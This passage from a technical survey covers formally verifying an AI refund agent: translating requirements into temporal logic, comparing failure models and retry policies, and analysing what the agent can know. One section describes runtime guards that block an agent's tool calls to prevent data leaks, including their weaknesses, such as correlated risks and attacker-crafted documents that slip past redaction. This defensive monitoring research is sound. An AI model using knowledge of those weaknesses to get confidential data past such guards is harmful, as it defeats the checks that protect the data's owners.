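More recent systems also produce valid formulas much more often than correct ones. Two formulas have the same meaning if exactly the same runs satisfy them, and *End-to-End Abstraction-Based Control with LLM-Enhanced NL-to-LTL Translation* (2026) uses a program called Spot to check this. The translation system in *NeuroNL2LTL* (2026) produced valid formulas 93.7% of the time and formulas with the right meaning 27.8% of the time. Its formulas passed automatic checks that they were valid, possible to satisfy and not trivially true 86.2% of the time, so at least 58% passed every check but had the wrong meaning. In *LTLGuard* (2026), extra software around the small model Mistral-7B raised the share of formulas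 with valid syntax from 10% to 93%, but the share with the right meaning only from 7% to about 40%.

These figures come from small or older models, and newer ones may do much better. *Automatic Translation of Unstructured Requirements into Linear Temporal Logic* (2026) tested current models with a few examples and no special training, and found them accurate enough for practical use. The remaining errors were systematic, though. Several models reversed the if-then in one requirement and left out one of the roles mentioned in another.

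A translator that handles logic perfectly can still mistake what the words refer to. English, Walker and colleagues (2025) found in *Verifiable Natural Language to Linear Temporal Logic Translation* that existing translators handle sentence structure reliably but struggle to connect it to the facts of a particular system. For a refund policy, that means deciding whether "refunded" stands for n ≥ 1 or for an "ok" response. Counting responses instead of effects is a mistake of this kind, and the resulting formula is still well-formed.

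One remedy is to use reviewed templates, where an expert writes and checks a small set of patterns, such as "at most k times" or "A only if B", and a language model or a person only picks a pattern and fills in the blanks. Using templates prevents reversed implications, but someone still has to check that the right facts went into the blanks.

Another way to check the formula is to test it on short runs whose verdict is already known. English, Walker and colleagues include sample runs in their benchmark for this purpose. For the refund agent, the following four runs would cover much of what needs testing.

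| Run | G(n ≤ 1) | F(n ≥ 1) | G(done → n = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refund, "ok", (1, 0); done | true | true | true |
| Refund, timeout, (1, 0); refund, "ok", (2, 0); done | false | true | false |
| Refund, timeout, (0, 0); done | true | false | false |
| Refund, timeout, (0, 1); refund, "ok", (1, 1); done; late commit, (2, 0) | false | true | false |

If a translator reverses the implication and writes G(n = 1 → done), the ordinary run in the top row fails, because the service books the refund before the agent reports it. If the translator counts "ok" responses, the run with a lost response passes when it should fail. A checker that stops at "done" gives the wrong verdict on the run with the late commit. A person who handles refunds can supply the correct verdicts without being able to read the formulas.

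Dantas and colleagues suggest finding such runs automatically, with a program that takes two translations of the same sentence and searches for a run that satisfies one but not the other. For G(n ≤ 1) and G(k ≤ 1), it could return the run with one "ok" and two refunds, and the person who wrote the policy would only have to decide whether to allow that run.

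## Choosing what failures to allow: worst-case, limited or random

Whether the refund agent meets its four requirements depends on how the network and the payment service can fail. If they can lose every request, no agent can guarantee a refund, but if they can lose at most one, sending two requests is enough to get one through. The designer has to choose which failures to allow before running a check, and there are five main options.

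| Failure assumption | What the tools may do | What a proof establishes |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarial | Any outcome in the model, at any time and any number of times | The property holds in every run |
| Fair | Any outcome, but if the agent repeats a call for ever, every possible outcome keeps recurring | The agent reaches its goal eventually |
| At most k faults | Any outcome, with no more than k faults in a run | The property holds in every run with k faults or fewer |
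| Fixed probabilities | Each outcome at a known rate | The property holds with a known probability |
| Intervals | Each outcome at a rate somewhere in a known range | The probability lies between two limits |

Under the adversarial assumption, the check covers every outcome in the model, however unlikely. The assumption doesn't require an actual attacker. For the refund agent, the check excludes double delivery because the model doesn't include it.

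*Science of Safe AI* (2025), the report of a workshop that Rajeev Alur organised for researchers funded by the US National Science Foundation, compares worst-case guarantees with probabilistic ones. Worst-case guarantees are stronger but hard to obtain for large systems. Probabilistic guarantees are more feasible, but they can miss rare events and depend on assumptions about the system's inputs that may not hold. Some participants also worried that exaggerating the worst case could make systems so cautious that they become less safe. An agent that never retries, in case something goes wrong, will leave some customers without their money.

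### Strong, strong cyclic and fault-tolerant plans

Research on automated planning defines the adversarial, fair and limited-fault assumptions exactly. In this literature, a plan is a policy for reaching a goal. For the refund agent, let the goal be one refund with nothing in flight (n = 1 and p = 0).

Cimatti, Pistore and colleagues (2003), in *Weak, Strong, and Strong Cyclic Planning via Symbolic Model Checking*, call a plan weak if it has some chance of reaching the goal and strong if it is certain to. A strong cyclic plan works by trial and error. It may go round in a loop, but it can always still finish, and if it finishes it has reached the goal. Jensen, Veloso and Bryant (2004), in *Fault Tolerant Planning*, write the definitions in a logic where A means "on every run from here" and E means "on some run from here":

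- weak: EF goal
- strong: AF goal
- strong cyclic: AG EF goal

A single refund call is a weak plan. There is no strong plan, because the network can lose every request the agent sends. Resending until an "ok" arrives is not a strong cyclic plan, because the service may book two refunds. The goal is then unreachable, since the number of refunds, n, never decreases.

An idempotency key fixes this. The agent sends this identifier with a request so that the service carries out the request at most once, even if the agent repeats it. If every attempt has the same key, n cannot exceed 1 and the next attempt can always succeed, so resending until "ok" becomes a strong cyclic plan.

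A strong plan is one that works if outcomes are adversarial, and a strong cyclic plan is one that works if they are fair. Rodriguez, Bonet and colleagues (2021), in *Flexible FOND Planning with Explicit Fairness Assumptions*, prove both equivalences. Aminof, De Giacomo and Rubin (2019), in *Stochastic Fairness and Language-Theoretic Fairness in Planning on Nondeterministic Domains*, express fairness as a formula, for every state s, action a and possible next state s′:

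G F(s ∧ a) → G F(s ∧ a ∧ X s′)

If the agent takes action a in state s infinitely often, then each possible outcome s′ must follow infinitely often. When the task is only to reach a goal, this is equivalent to assuming that every outcome has some unknown probability above zero and requiring the agent to succeed with probability 1. The exact probabilities make no difference, so the designer doesn't need to measure them.

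Aminof and colleagues show that the two ideas differ for goals about patterns over time, and that some published planning algorithms wrongly treated them as equivalent. Suppose a monitoring agent must keep pinging a service until three pings in a row succeed. A service that strictly alternates between answering and timing out is fair by the formula, since both outcomes recur forever, but the agent never gets three answers in a row. If the outcomes were random, the agent would eventually get three in a row with probability 1.

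Fairness doesn't limit how long success can take, so it can't help a refund agent that is allowed only one retry. It also can't help prove G(n ≤ 1), because a double payment happens after finitely many steps, and any finite run, however unlucky, can be the beginning of a fair one. The same is true of any other safety property of this model, so a designer who needs fairness to prove one has made a mistake.

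The designer can make different assumptions about different tools. *Compact Policies for Fully-Observable Non-Deterministic Planning as SAT* (2018) describes planning problems in which some actions are tagged "fair" and the rest are not. For the refund agent, the designer could treat queries as fair and refund requests as adversarial. Rodriguez and colleagues also allow conditions on fairness, such as treating an action as fair only if the agent takes certain other actions finitely often. For example, an agent that polls a batch job will eventually see it finish, unless the agent keeps restarting the job.

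### At most k faults

Jensen and colleagues start from the observation that in practice most actions have one intended result and fail only occasionally. Their example of a system built on this basis is an aircraft with two engines, which can survive the loss of one but perhaps not of both. An n-fault-tolerant plan reaches the goal in every run with at most n faults. (Their n is the k of the table, and has nothing to do with the number of refunds.)

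One way to find a fault-tolerant plan is to add a fault counter f to each state. An intended result leaves f unchanged. A fault raises f by one and can occur only while f is below a set limit. A strong plan for this enlarged model is a fault-tolerant plan for the original one, so existing planning programs can find it. An ordinary model checker can use the same counter to verify a policy that is already written.

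For a limit of one fault, they also built a faster method that works backwards from the goal and grows a main plan and a recovery plan together. It adds an action to the main plan only when the recovery plan covers every state the action's failure could lead to. When they applied fault-tolerant planning to a model of NASA's Deep Space One probe, they could include only two of the four original errors, because the electrical system had no backup for the others.

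In a later paper also called *Fault Tolerant Planning*, Domshlak (2013) describes the approach as a middle way between extreme optimism and extreme pessimism. His example is a robot that may get a flat tyre on several stretches of its route. If the planner allows no faults, the robot drives straight to its destination. If it allows one, the robot stops to pick up a spare tyre on the way, and if it allows two, the robot first makes a detour to collect a second spare. When each action has a single intended result, finding a plan that tolerates a limited number of faults is no harder in the worst case than planning with no faults, but allowing unlimited faults makes the problem harder.

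These definitions all assume that the agent can see the state. An agent that could see p could tolerate one fault by resending the request in (0, 0) and waiting in (0, 1). The refund agent cannot do this because its read-back returns 0 in both states.

### Three retry policies with fixed probabilities

Suppose now that the designer knows how often each outcome occurs. Let every refund call have these outcomes, whatever happened to earlier calls:

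- With probability 0.90, the service books the refund and "ok" arrives.
- With probability 0.05, the service books the refund and the response gets lost.
- With probability 0.01, the request is late, and the service books it after the agent's last step.
- With probability 0.04, the request gets lost, and the service never books it.

The agent therefore sees a timeout in 10% of calls, but the service eventually books 96% of requests. Without retries, the customer gets one refund with probability 0.96 and none with probability 0.04.

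This example compares three policies that allow one retry after a timeout. Blind retry resends the request immediately. Read-back then retry lists the refunds first and resends only if the list is empty. Same-key retry resends immediately, but with the original request's idempotency key. The calculation covers each possible outcome of the first call.

| Policy | Two refunds | One refund | No refund |
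|---|---|---|---|
| Blind retry | (0.05 + 0.01) × 0.96 = 0.0576 | 0.90 + 0.06 × 0.04 + 0.04 × 0.96 = 0.9408 | 0.04 × 0.04 = 0.0016 |
| Read-back then retry | 0.01 × 0.96 = 0.0096 | 0.90 + 0.05 + 0.01 × 0.04 + 0.04 × 0.96 = 0.9888 | 0.04 × 0.04 = 0.0016 |
| Same-key retry | 0 | 1 − 0.0016 = 0.9984 | 0.04 × 0.04 = 0.0016 |

An agent that retries blindly pays twice if the service processes the first request without the agent learning of it and then processes the second. Checking the service's records before retrying prevents this when only the response was lost, but not when the first request arrives after the check. If both requests carry the same idempotency key, the service discards whichever it receives second.

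The fourth requirement was that exactly one refund happens in the end with probability at least 0.99. Same-key retry meets it, and read-back then retry narrowly misses. Blind retry does worse than not retrying, lowering the chance of exactly one refund from 0.96 to 0.9408. It refunds most of the 4% of customers whose first request got lost, but it pays 5.76% of customers twice. More retries would make this slightly worse. An agent that keeps resending without a key until it gets an "ok" eventually pays everyone, but it pays 6.25% of customers more than once.

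At a company that issues a million refunds a year, blind retry would cause 57,600 double payments and read-back then retry would cause 9,600. These figures are based on the chances of a double payment before a run begins, which change once the agent has observed something. They also hold only if the agent follows its policy, which real language models don't always do.

### The same policies with chosen faults

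We can replace the probabilities with an opponent who chooses the faults. A fault is any outcome of a refund call other than a booked refund with an "ok" response.

A single fault can make blind retry pay twice. If the opponent discards the first response, the agent sends a second request, which also succeeds. A single fault can also defeat read-back then retry, but it has to be a late commit. Both policies therefore fail at k = 1 under the limited-fault assumption, although read-back then retry's chance of paying twice is one-sixth of blind retry's. The read-back is worth having because it lowers that chance, but it doesn't solve the problem.

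A single same-key retry tolerates any one fault. If the first request gets lost, the second one succeeds. If the first request is late or its response gets lost, the service books one refund and ignores the other request. With two faults, the adversary can lose both requests, leaving the customer without a refund. An agent that may send k + 1 requests with the same key tolerates k faults, but an adversary with no fault limit can lose every request, so no retry policy can guarantee completion. Same-key retry still guarantees that the customer is never paid twice.

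Limiting the number of faults also makes it easy to find a rough probability of success. Same-key retry can fail only if both calls have a fault, which happens with probability 0.10 × 0.10 = 0.01, so it succeeds with probability at least 0.99. The true probability is 0.9984, but the lower bound is enough to meet the requirement, and calculating it takes only the share of calls that time out, which is available from the agent's log.

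*Fault-Tolerant Planning Under Uncertainty* likewise combines fault likelihoods with a limit on the number of faults, because considering every possible error makes the number of reachable states grow dramatically.

### How far the probabilities can be trusted

The late share of 0.01 is the least certain number in the example and has the most influence on read-back then retry. Suppose the designer knows only that it lies between 0.005 and 0.03, with the share of lost requests still at 0.04. The policy then pays twice with a probability between

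0.005 × 0.96 = 0.0048 and 0.03 × 0.96 = 0.0288

The chance of exactly one refund ranges from 0.9936 down to 0.9696, so the policy meets the 0.99 requirement only if the late share is at most 0.00875. Same-key retry gives the same result for every late share in the interval, because a late request doesn't harm it.

If several rates are uncertain, their worst values depend on the property being checked. Suppose the share of lost requests is between 0.02 and 0.08. The chance of no refund is highest at 0.08, where it is 0.0064. But the chance of two refunds is highest at 0.02, because the second request is then most likely to get through. With a late share of 0.03, the chance of two refunds is then 0.03 × 0.98 = 0.0294. Checking only one "pessimistic" set of rates can therefore miss the worst case for one of the properties.

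#### Failures that coincide

The figure of 0.0016 for no refund comes from multiplying 0.04 by 0.04, which is valid only if each request is lost independently of the other. Real failures often have a common cause. If the payment service is down for ten minutes, it will lose the first request and very probably a retry sent five seconds later. In the extreme case, the second request is lost whenever the first one is, and the chance of no refund is 0.04, the same as without a retry.

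This makes same-key retry fail the 0.99 requirement, since the chance of exactly one refund falls to 0.96. With weaker correlation, the policy still meets the requirement as long as the second request is lost in at most a quarter of the cases where the first one was. Waiting longer before the retry should help if outages are short.

Correlation hardly affects the probability of a double payment. Read-back then retry can pay twice only if the first request is late, so correlation can raise its probability from 0.0096 to at most 0.01. The probability for same-key retry stays at zero because it isn't calculated by multiplying probabilities.

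#### Estimating the rates

The designer can estimate a failure rate by auditing a sample of calls. If k of N independent calls failed, the Clopper-Pearson method gives an upper limit for the true rate at a chosen level of confidence. When no calls failed, the 95% limit is the rate u at which a clean sample would have only a 5% chance:

(1 − u)^N = 0.05

For 300 calls, u is 0.0099. If an audit of 300 calls finds no silent failures, the true rate could still be about 1%, which is also the late share at which read-back then retry misses its target. One failure in the sample would raise the upper limit to about 1.6%.

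Stricter requirements need far larger samples. Suppose the company wants at most one double payment in 10,000 refunds and relies on read-back then retry. The late share must then be below about 0.0001. To show this with 95% confidence, the company would have to audit nearly 29,000 calls and find no late commits. Asking the payment service for idempotency keys would probably be easier.

The audit also needs ground truth, an independent record of what each call did, because the agent's log doesn't show silent failures. For refunds, that record is the payment service's ledger. The auditor has to wait long enough for late requests to arrive before checking it, since a check after one minute would count a request that commits an hour later as lost. *Science of Safe AI* names the lack of ground truth as the main limitation of checking systems while they run.

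The calls must also be independent. For example, three hundred calls made on one quiet afternoon are poor evidence about a service that fails during the monthly billing run.

### Bounds that hold under any correlation

Solko-Breslin, Mudrakarta and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient and Sound Probabilistic Verification for AI Agents*, deal with uncertain rates and coinciding failures together. They compute an upper limit on the probability that a tool call breaks a rule, and the limit holds however the uncertain facts are correlated. Their main application is preventing leaks, where a guard must decide whether an agent may send data outside the company but has only a classifier's estimate of whether the data is confidential.

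In one of their examples, an agent tries to pass on material from two messages, which it must not do if either refers to a certain company. The classifier gives a probability of 0.45 that the first message refers to the company and 0.25 that the second does. A guard that tests each message separately against a threshold of 0.50 allows the call. But the probability that at least one message refers to the company is about 0.59 if the two are independent. It reaches its maximum, 0.45 + 0.25 = 0.70, if the two messages never both refer to the company. A guard that compares this worst case with 0.50 blocks the call.

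Correlated failures can also make a safeguard weaker than it looks. If a redaction tool misses confidential text with probability p, running it twice on the same file leaves the risk at p, because a tool that missed the text the first time will miss it again. Treating the two runs as independent would wrongly give p², the same error as treating a retry during an outage as independent of the first attempt.

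The two effects can occur together. An agent redacts a file that is confidential with probability 0.9, using a tool that fails with probability 0.1, and merges the result with a second file that is confidential with probability 0.2. If the tool's failure and the confidentiality of each file are independent, the merged file is confidential with probability 0.09 + 0.2 − 0.09 × 0.2 = 0.272. In the worst case, the tool fails only when the first file is confidential and the second is not, so the probability is 0.1 + 0.2 = 0.3. The difference is small, but a guard that blocks at 0.3 would allow the call under independence and block it in the worst case.

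#### The relaxation

The guard translates the agent's calls into logical rules, such as "a copy of a confidential file is confidential". Each basic fact gets a lower and an upper limit on its probability. The exact calculation then finds the highest probability of a violation under any joint distribution that respects these limits and rules. It is a linear program with one variable for each combination of true and false facts. With 20 facts it has more than a million variables, too many for a guard that has to answer while the agent waits.

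Solko-Breslin and colleagues therefore solve an easier problem, called a relaxation. It keeps only the probability of each fact and of each pair of facts, so its size grows with the square of the number of facts. This works because any rule with many conditions can be split into rules with two. The guard can also use any knowledge that two facts are independent, or that they tend to occur together or apart.

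Every real joint distribution satisfies the conditions of the easier problem, so its maximum can't be lower than the true maximum. It may be higher, because some solutions of the easier problem match no real distribution. The guard may therefore block an acceptable call, but it never allows one whose worst-case risk exceeds the threshold.

#### The benchmark results

They tested the method on 197 runs of shell commands from the Intercode-NL2Bash benchmark and 377 agent runs from ATBench, leaving out runs with more than 12 facts and rules in total. "Security" was the share of unsafe calls that the guard blocked, and "utility" was the share of blocked calls that were unsafe. They used thresholds of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8.

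| Method | Security, Intercode | Utility, Intercode | Security, ATBench | Utility, ATBench | Average time, Intercode / ATBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relaxation | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.983–1.000 | 0.2 s / 0.3 s |
| Praline, an earlier method with sound limits | 1.000 | 0.971–0.979 | 1.000 | 0.996–1.000 | 1.0 s / 7.2 s |
| Simulation that assumes independence | 0.600–0.702 | 1.000 | 0.787–0.919 | 1.000 | not given |
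| Separate threshold for each fact | 0.702–0.939 | 0.969–1.000 | 0.835–0.965 | 0.949–1.000 | not given |

The relaxation was guaranteed perfect security scores, because a call counted as unsafe if its exact worst-case risk exceeded the threshold, and the relaxation provably never underestimates that risk. Since the worst case defined which calls were unsafe, the low scores for independence show how often it underestimates the worst-case risk, not how often data would have leaked. The probabilities in these runs were random numbers, not measurements of real classifiers. The experiment does show that the relaxation rarely overestimates risk by enough to cause a wrong decision, and that it is fast enough to use while an agent is running.

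Assuming independence can also be too cautious. When the experimenters specified that all the input files tended to be confidential together, the true worst-case risk fell, because a merged file is less likely to contain anything confidential if the risks overlap. At the strictest threshold, simulation with independent facts had a utility of 0.606, so about four in ten of its blocks were unnecessary. The relaxation scored 0.982 because it could use the information about overlap.

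The method works poorly on long runs. If many uncertain facts feed into one result and nothing is known about their correlation, the limit can climb to 1 even when each risk is tiny, and the guard then blocks everything. The method was also slower than Praline on six larger problems about leaks in cryptographic software (1.9 seconds versus 0.3). Someone also has to write down in advance what each tool does to the data, which is impractical for agents that write and run their own scripts.

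### When someone can cause the failures

Solko-Breslin and colleagues assume that an attacker may influence the agent's instructions and data, and may know the tools, the rules and the failure rates, but cannot influence whether a tool fails. They say the last assumption could be justified if a tool receives input only from sources the attacker can't influence, or if it is robust to anything the attacker could do to its input. They leave it to others to check whether either condition holds.

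Someone who writes part of a document can phrase it so that a redaction tool misses the confidential part. The failure rate measured in an audit of ordinary documents then no longer applies. A calculation that allows for any correlation between failures doesn't solve this, because it still takes the rate of each failure as given.

A customer has a motive to make the agent send a refund twice. The customer might be able to slow the payment service down, perhaps by flooding it with requests just as the agent sends the refund. If this reliably makes the first request late, read-back then retry pays twice with a probability of up to 0.96, even if an honest audit put the late share at 1%. The customer could also repeat the attack on the next invoice.

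Probabilities suit failures that nobody controls, such as a dropped connection. If someone could both cause a failure and gain from it, the designer should use the adversarial assumption for the property that person wants to break. If there is good reason to think an attacker can interfere only a few times per run, a limit of k faults may be enough, as long as the model lets the attacker choose when the faults happen.

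The refund agent can therefore be checked under different failure assumptions for different requirements. G(n ≤ 1) should hold under adversarial failures, because customers can profit from a second refund. Of the three policies, only same-key retry passes that check. For the requirement that a refund happens at all, measured failure probabilities are usually reasonable, since customers have no motive to block their own refunds. A third party who wants to disrupt the company might block refunds, and no retry policy can prevent that.

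## Working out what the agent can know

The refund agent can't see the state, so its policy can depend only on its own calls and their responses. To find out which policies the agent can follow, the designer has to work out which states remain possible after each sequence of calls and responses.

Such a sequence is called an observation. It does not record silent steps or which of the three possible outcomes of a timeout occurred. Two runs are observation-equivalent if they give the agent the same observation. The belief set after an observation contains every state in which a run with that observation can end. The agent knows a fact about the current state if the fact is true in every state of its belief set.

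In *Runtime Verification*, a set of lecture notes on checking systems while they run, Bollig (2026) derives several consequences of defining knowledge this way. The agent can know only what is true, provided the model is right. Once it knows that something has happened, it continues to know this. That assumes the agent remembers its whole observation, which a language model may not do if early messages have dropped out of its context. Even with the complete log, a language model may draw the wrong conclusion, so the belief set is best seen as an upper limit on what any agent could infer from the log.

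### Updating the belief set

The agent doesn't have to go back through the whole log after each call. It can calculate the new belief set from the old one, the action it took and the response it got:

1. Apply the action to each state in the old set, and list every response and next state that the model allows.
2. Keep the next states that come with the response the agent received.
3. Add every state that silent steps can reach from these.

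If B is the old set, a the action and r the response, the new set is

B′ = { t : s –(a, r)→ s′ and s′ –τ\*→ t, for some s in B and some s′ }

where τ\* stands for any number of silent steps, including none.

Bollig proves by induction that this kind of update gives exactly the states that are still possible. Every run that fits the longer observation is a run that fits the shorter one plus one more step, and the update collects precisely those steps. In his main version, the observer notices every step, even one that reveals nothing else, so there are no silent steps. In one of his examples, a system sends the signal p at every step, except that a hidden error replaces one p with a blank. An observer who notices the blank can identify the error. If blanks were invisible, the observer would get the same unbroken series of p's with or without the error. A late commit is invisible to the agent,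 which receives nothing when the service books the refund. Bollig describes the variant with invisible steps in a note and says that his constructions extend to it.

The table applies the update to an agent that requests a refund, gets a timeout and then keeps reading the list.

| What the agent does and sees | States that fit the response | Belief set after adding silent steps |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | (0, 0) | (0, 0) |
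| Refund call, timeout | (0, 0), (0, 1), (1, 0) | (0, 0), (0, 1), (1, 0) |
| Read-back, 0 | (0, 0), (0, 1) | (0, 0), (0, 1), (1, 0) |
| Read-back, 0 | (0, 0), (0, 1) | (0, 0), (0, 1), (1, 0) |
| Read-back, 1 | (1, 0) | (1, 0) |

The first empty read-back rules out (1, 0), because the list would have contained a refund in that state. But if the state was (0, 1), the request in flight may commit before the agent does anything else, and this puts (1, 0) back. The belief set is then the same as before the read-back. The next empty read-back starts from the same set and gives the same result, so a hundred of them leave the agent exactly where it was after the timeout. (A hundred empty read-backs would probably make a late request less likely. The belief set records only what is possible, and likelihoods need a separate calculation.)

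The designer can use a belief set to determine which actions are safe. A refund call is safe only if n + p = 0 in every state of the set, because in any other state the call may lead to a second refund. Reporting "done" is safe only if every state is (1, 0). If (0, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 0) are all possible, neither action is safe, but the agent can read the list again or escalate to a person.

### Why no policy is both safe and sure to finish

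No policy can guarantee both G(n ≤ 1) and F(n ≥ 1) in the refund model without keys. Suppose a policy never pays the customer twice, and its first refund call times out. As long as every read-back returns 0, the belief set contains (0, 1), so the policy can't send a second request. If the first request was lost, every read-back will return 0 forever, the policy will never resend, and the customer will never get the money.

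Limiting the number of faults doesn't help, because this argument needs only one. Assuming fairness, meaning that a request will eventually get through if the agent keeps sending it, doesn't help either, because the agent can't safely keep sending it. Choosing at random whether to resend also doesn't help. If there is any chance that the agent resends after a series of empty read-backs, then in some run it resends while the first request is still in flight. Li's corresponding impossibility result covers agents that have a clock but use services with no limit on delay.

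Resending anyway also limits what the agent can find out later. Suppose it sends the second request and gets "ok". The possible states are now (1, 0), (1, 1) and (2, 0). A read-back of 1 rules out (2, 0), but a late commit from (1, 1) can make that state possible again. The agent may still discover that it has paid twice, but it can no longer confirm that it has paid only once, however often it checks.

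### What a time limit or a key changes

Suppose the payment service guarantees that it will book a late request within 60 seconds of the timeout or not at all. The model now needs a clock to track how many seconds each request in flight has left. After 60 seconds no request can be in flight, so waiting alone reduces the belief set to (0, 0) and (1, 0). If a read-back then returns 1, the agent can report "done". If it returns 0, the state must be (0, 0), and the agent can safely send the request again. If the second request also times out, the agent waits and reads again. With this policy, the agent never pays twice, and under the fairness assumption it eventually succeeds.

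The agent has to wait out the 60 seconds in which the refund could arrive, and only then read the list. If it reads an empty list after ten seconds and then waits out the rest, it still doesn't know whether the refund arrived in the meantime. If the list can be up to 120 seconds out of date, like some search results in Li's test environment, an empty list read after 60 seconds may predate the refund. The agent must then wait 180 seconds, the sum of the two limits, before an empty list proves that the refund didn't arrive.

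With an idempotency key, the agent can safely repeat a request after a timeout by using the same key, even though the belief set still contains the same three states. *Callability Is Not Operability* traced the difficulty to states that look the same but call for different actions. A time limit allows the agent to distinguish those states, while a key makes the same action right in all of them. Once a repeat gets an "ok", the belief set contains only (1, 0), and the agent can report "done".

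Both remedies assume that the service's guarantee holds. If a request can take two hours, the true state may be missing from the belief set, and the agent will treat something false as certain. The agent can sometimes detect this error. Suppose the belief set contains only (0, 0), and a read-back returns 1 although the agent has sent nothing since. No state in the set fits this response, so the set becomes empty, which proves to the designer that the model left something out. By then the agent may already have acted on the mistake.

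### Rules that depend on hidden differences

Ideally, the refund agent would resend a request if it got lost but not if it is still in flight. The proof above shows that the agent can't follow this rule. For larger systems, supervisory control theory gives designers an automatic test of whether an agent can follow a given rule. In this branch of engineering, a controller keeps a system within its permitted runs by blocking certain events. Lin and Wonham (1988), in *On observability of discrete-event systems*, classify events by whether the controller can block them (controllable) and whether it can see them (observable).

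Let L be the set of runs that the system can produce, M the set of permitted runs (including their beginnings), and P(s) what remains of a run s after removing its hidden events. In the form given by Hu, Miao and colleagues (2025), in *Active Prognosis and Diagnosis of Modular Discrete-Event Systems*, M is observable if, for every run s in M and every controllable event σ,

sσ ∈ L and sσ ∉ M imply s′σ ∉ M for every s′ in M with P(s′) = P(s)

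A set of permitted runs is observable if, whenever the controller has to block an event after one run, no permitted run continues with that event after a beginning that looks the same to the agent. The ideal refund rule fails this condition. Let s be a timeout with the request in flight, s′ a timeout with the request lost, and σ the second refund call. The rule forbids sσ and permits s′σ, but the agent can't tell s from s′. A controller can enforce a set of permitted runs exactly when the set is observable and doesn't require blocking an uncontrollable event, such as a timeout.

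Hu and colleagues state the definition for systems in which a state and an event determine the next state, but a timeout in the refund model can lead to three different states. *Why Event Observation*, which revisits Lin and Wonham's definition, shows that nondeterminism is closely related to unobservability. The designer can remove the mismatch by putting a hidden event ("request lost", "request late" or "response lost") before each timeout. The state and the event then determine the next state, although the agent can't see some of the events.

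A computer can test observability in polynomial time, meaning that the time grows at most as a fixed power of the size of the system. The test in Schmidt's university course handout, *Supervision Under Partial Observation*, takes time proportional to |Y|²·|X|, where Y is the set of states of the permitted behaviour and X is the set of states of the whole system. The union of two observable sets of permitted runs is not always observable. The designer therefore can't always build the most permissive enforceable rule by combining smaller ones, and there may be no single most permissive enforceable rule.

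### Diagnosability

The agent may not need to know immediately that its request got lost, as long as it eventually finds out. Meera Sampath and colleagues formalised this idea in *Diagnosability of Discrete-Event Systems* (1995). A hidden fault is diagnosable if there is a number N such that, once N steps have followed the fault, every run with the same observations also contains the fault. An observer who knows the model will then always recognise the fault within N steps, without false alarms.

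The definition requires the same N for all runs. Bollig shows why with a system in which a warning follows every error, but may take any length of time to appear. The observer always learns of an error eventually, but however long it waits without a warning, it can't rule out an error.

In the refund model, let the fault be "the request got lost". For any number m, compare these two runs:

- Run A: refund, timeout, with the request lost; then m read-backs, each returning 0.
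- Run B: refund, timeout, with the request late; then m read-backs, each returning 0; then the late commit.

The two observations are identical up to the last read-back, but only run A contains the fault. Such a pair exists for every m, so no N can satisfy the definition, and the loss is not diagnosable. Requiring every late request to commit eventually does not change this, because the request in run B does commit, but only after the last read-back.

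The agent can never know that a request got lost. For any run that contains a loss, there is an observation-equivalent run in which the request is merely late and commits after the agent's last read-back. Bollig calls this property opacity. People usually want opacity to protect secrets, so that an observer can never infer that some event took place.

#### Comparing two copies of the system

*A Note on Fault Diagnosis Algorithms* (Cassez, 2009) reviews a test that finds such pairs of runs automatically. It runs two copies of the system side by side, which must take every visible step together but can each take hidden steps on their own. The fault can occur only in the first copy, which records whether it has occurred. Every joint run is then a pair of observation-equivalent runs, and once the fault has occurred, only the first run contains it. If the two copies can continue from there for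 ever, with the first copy still taking steps, the fault is not diagnosable. A finite system can continue for ever only by going round a loop, so the test just has to search for such a loop.

The refund agent's loop is very short. After the timeout, the first copy is in (0, 0) with its request lost, and the second is in (0, 1) with its request in flight. A read-back returns 0 in both copies and changes neither state. A 60-second limit removes this loop because the second copy can't stay in (0, 1), so an agent that keeps reading the list will recognise the loss.

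If the system has |Q| states, the joint system has about 4·|Q|², and searching it for a loop takes time proportional to its size. An ordinary model checker such as SPIN can do the search, and if the fault is not diagnosable, it returns the two runs as a counterexample. Cassez also notes that a diagnosable fault is always detectable within 2·|Q|² steps, including hidden steps. In a system with 100 states, a fault that can stay hidden for more than 20,000 steps can therefore stay hidden for any length of time.

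The test takes little computation because it never constructs belief sets. A system with |Q| states can have up to 2^|Q| of them, so a complete diagnoser, which has an entry for each belief set that can arise, may be exponentially large. An agent can avoid building one by storing only its current belief set and updating it after every call. The refund model is small enough for either approach. If the agent sends only one refund request, only three belief sets can arise: the starting one, the one after a timeout, and the one that contains only (1, 0).

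#### Clocks and late observations

An observer with a clock can also use the timing of events as evidence. In one of Cassez's examples, a normal signal always arrives within 3 time units. If a fault can occur only after time 3, the two time ranges don't overlap, and the observer can tell from the signal's arrival time whether there was a fault. If the fault can occur from just after time 2, the ranges overlap. A signal at 2.7 could then be normal or faulty, and no later observation settles the question, so the fault is not diagnosable.

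An agent can also learn from the absence of an event, but only if it is running when the time for that event has passed. Bollig describes a system in which either an error produces an event before time 1, or nothing happens until after time 100. An observer with a clock knows at time 1 that no error occurred. A program that runs only when an event arrives can't conclude this for another 99 time units. The refund agent has the same problem during its 60-second wait, since the service may send nothing when the minute is over. The harness therefore needs a timer to run the agent again.

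So far, every observation has reached the observer immediately. In *Fault Diagnosis and Prognosis in Partially-Observed Discrete Event Systems with Delayed Observations*, Wang, Baldi and colleagues (2026) study observers whose information arrives late, but within a known number of steps. Their example is an air heating unit. A sensor reports dust, then the fan vibrates and fails, which no sensor detects, and at the next step another sensor reports a high temperature. The observer has to recognise the failure within three steps. If reports can take three steps to arrive, the observer may by then have received only the dust report, which also fits a unit whose fan hasn't failed yet, so the failure is not diagnosable in the required time. If reports take at most two steps, the high-temperature report arrives in time. A high temperature follows dust only when the fan has failed, so the observer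 can then diagnose the failure.

In this example, the slower reports would also be good enough if the observer had four steps instead of three. The delay uses up part of the time available for diagnosis, just as the lag of a stale list adds to the time the refund agent has to wait. To check the condition in general, Wang and colleagues build a belief set in which each state also has a delay counter. This takes about as long as building ordinary belief sets, so it can take exponential time. Their method handles a single known limit on the delay, and they leave multiple delays and random ones to later work. If there is no limit, as with late commits in the untimed refund model, the method does not apply because the counter has no starting value.

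### The cost of finding a policy

The test with two copies takes the system's behaviour as given, but an agent can choose actions that reveal more. In *Active Diagnosis of Discrete-Event Systems*, Sampath, Lafortune and Teneketzis (1998) argue that engineers should design the controller and the diagnosis together, since the controller affects which faults anyone can diagnose. For example, with a 60-second limit, the refund agent learns that its request got lost only if it then reads the list. Without the limit, if it sends a second request too soon, it can never confirm that it made only one payment.

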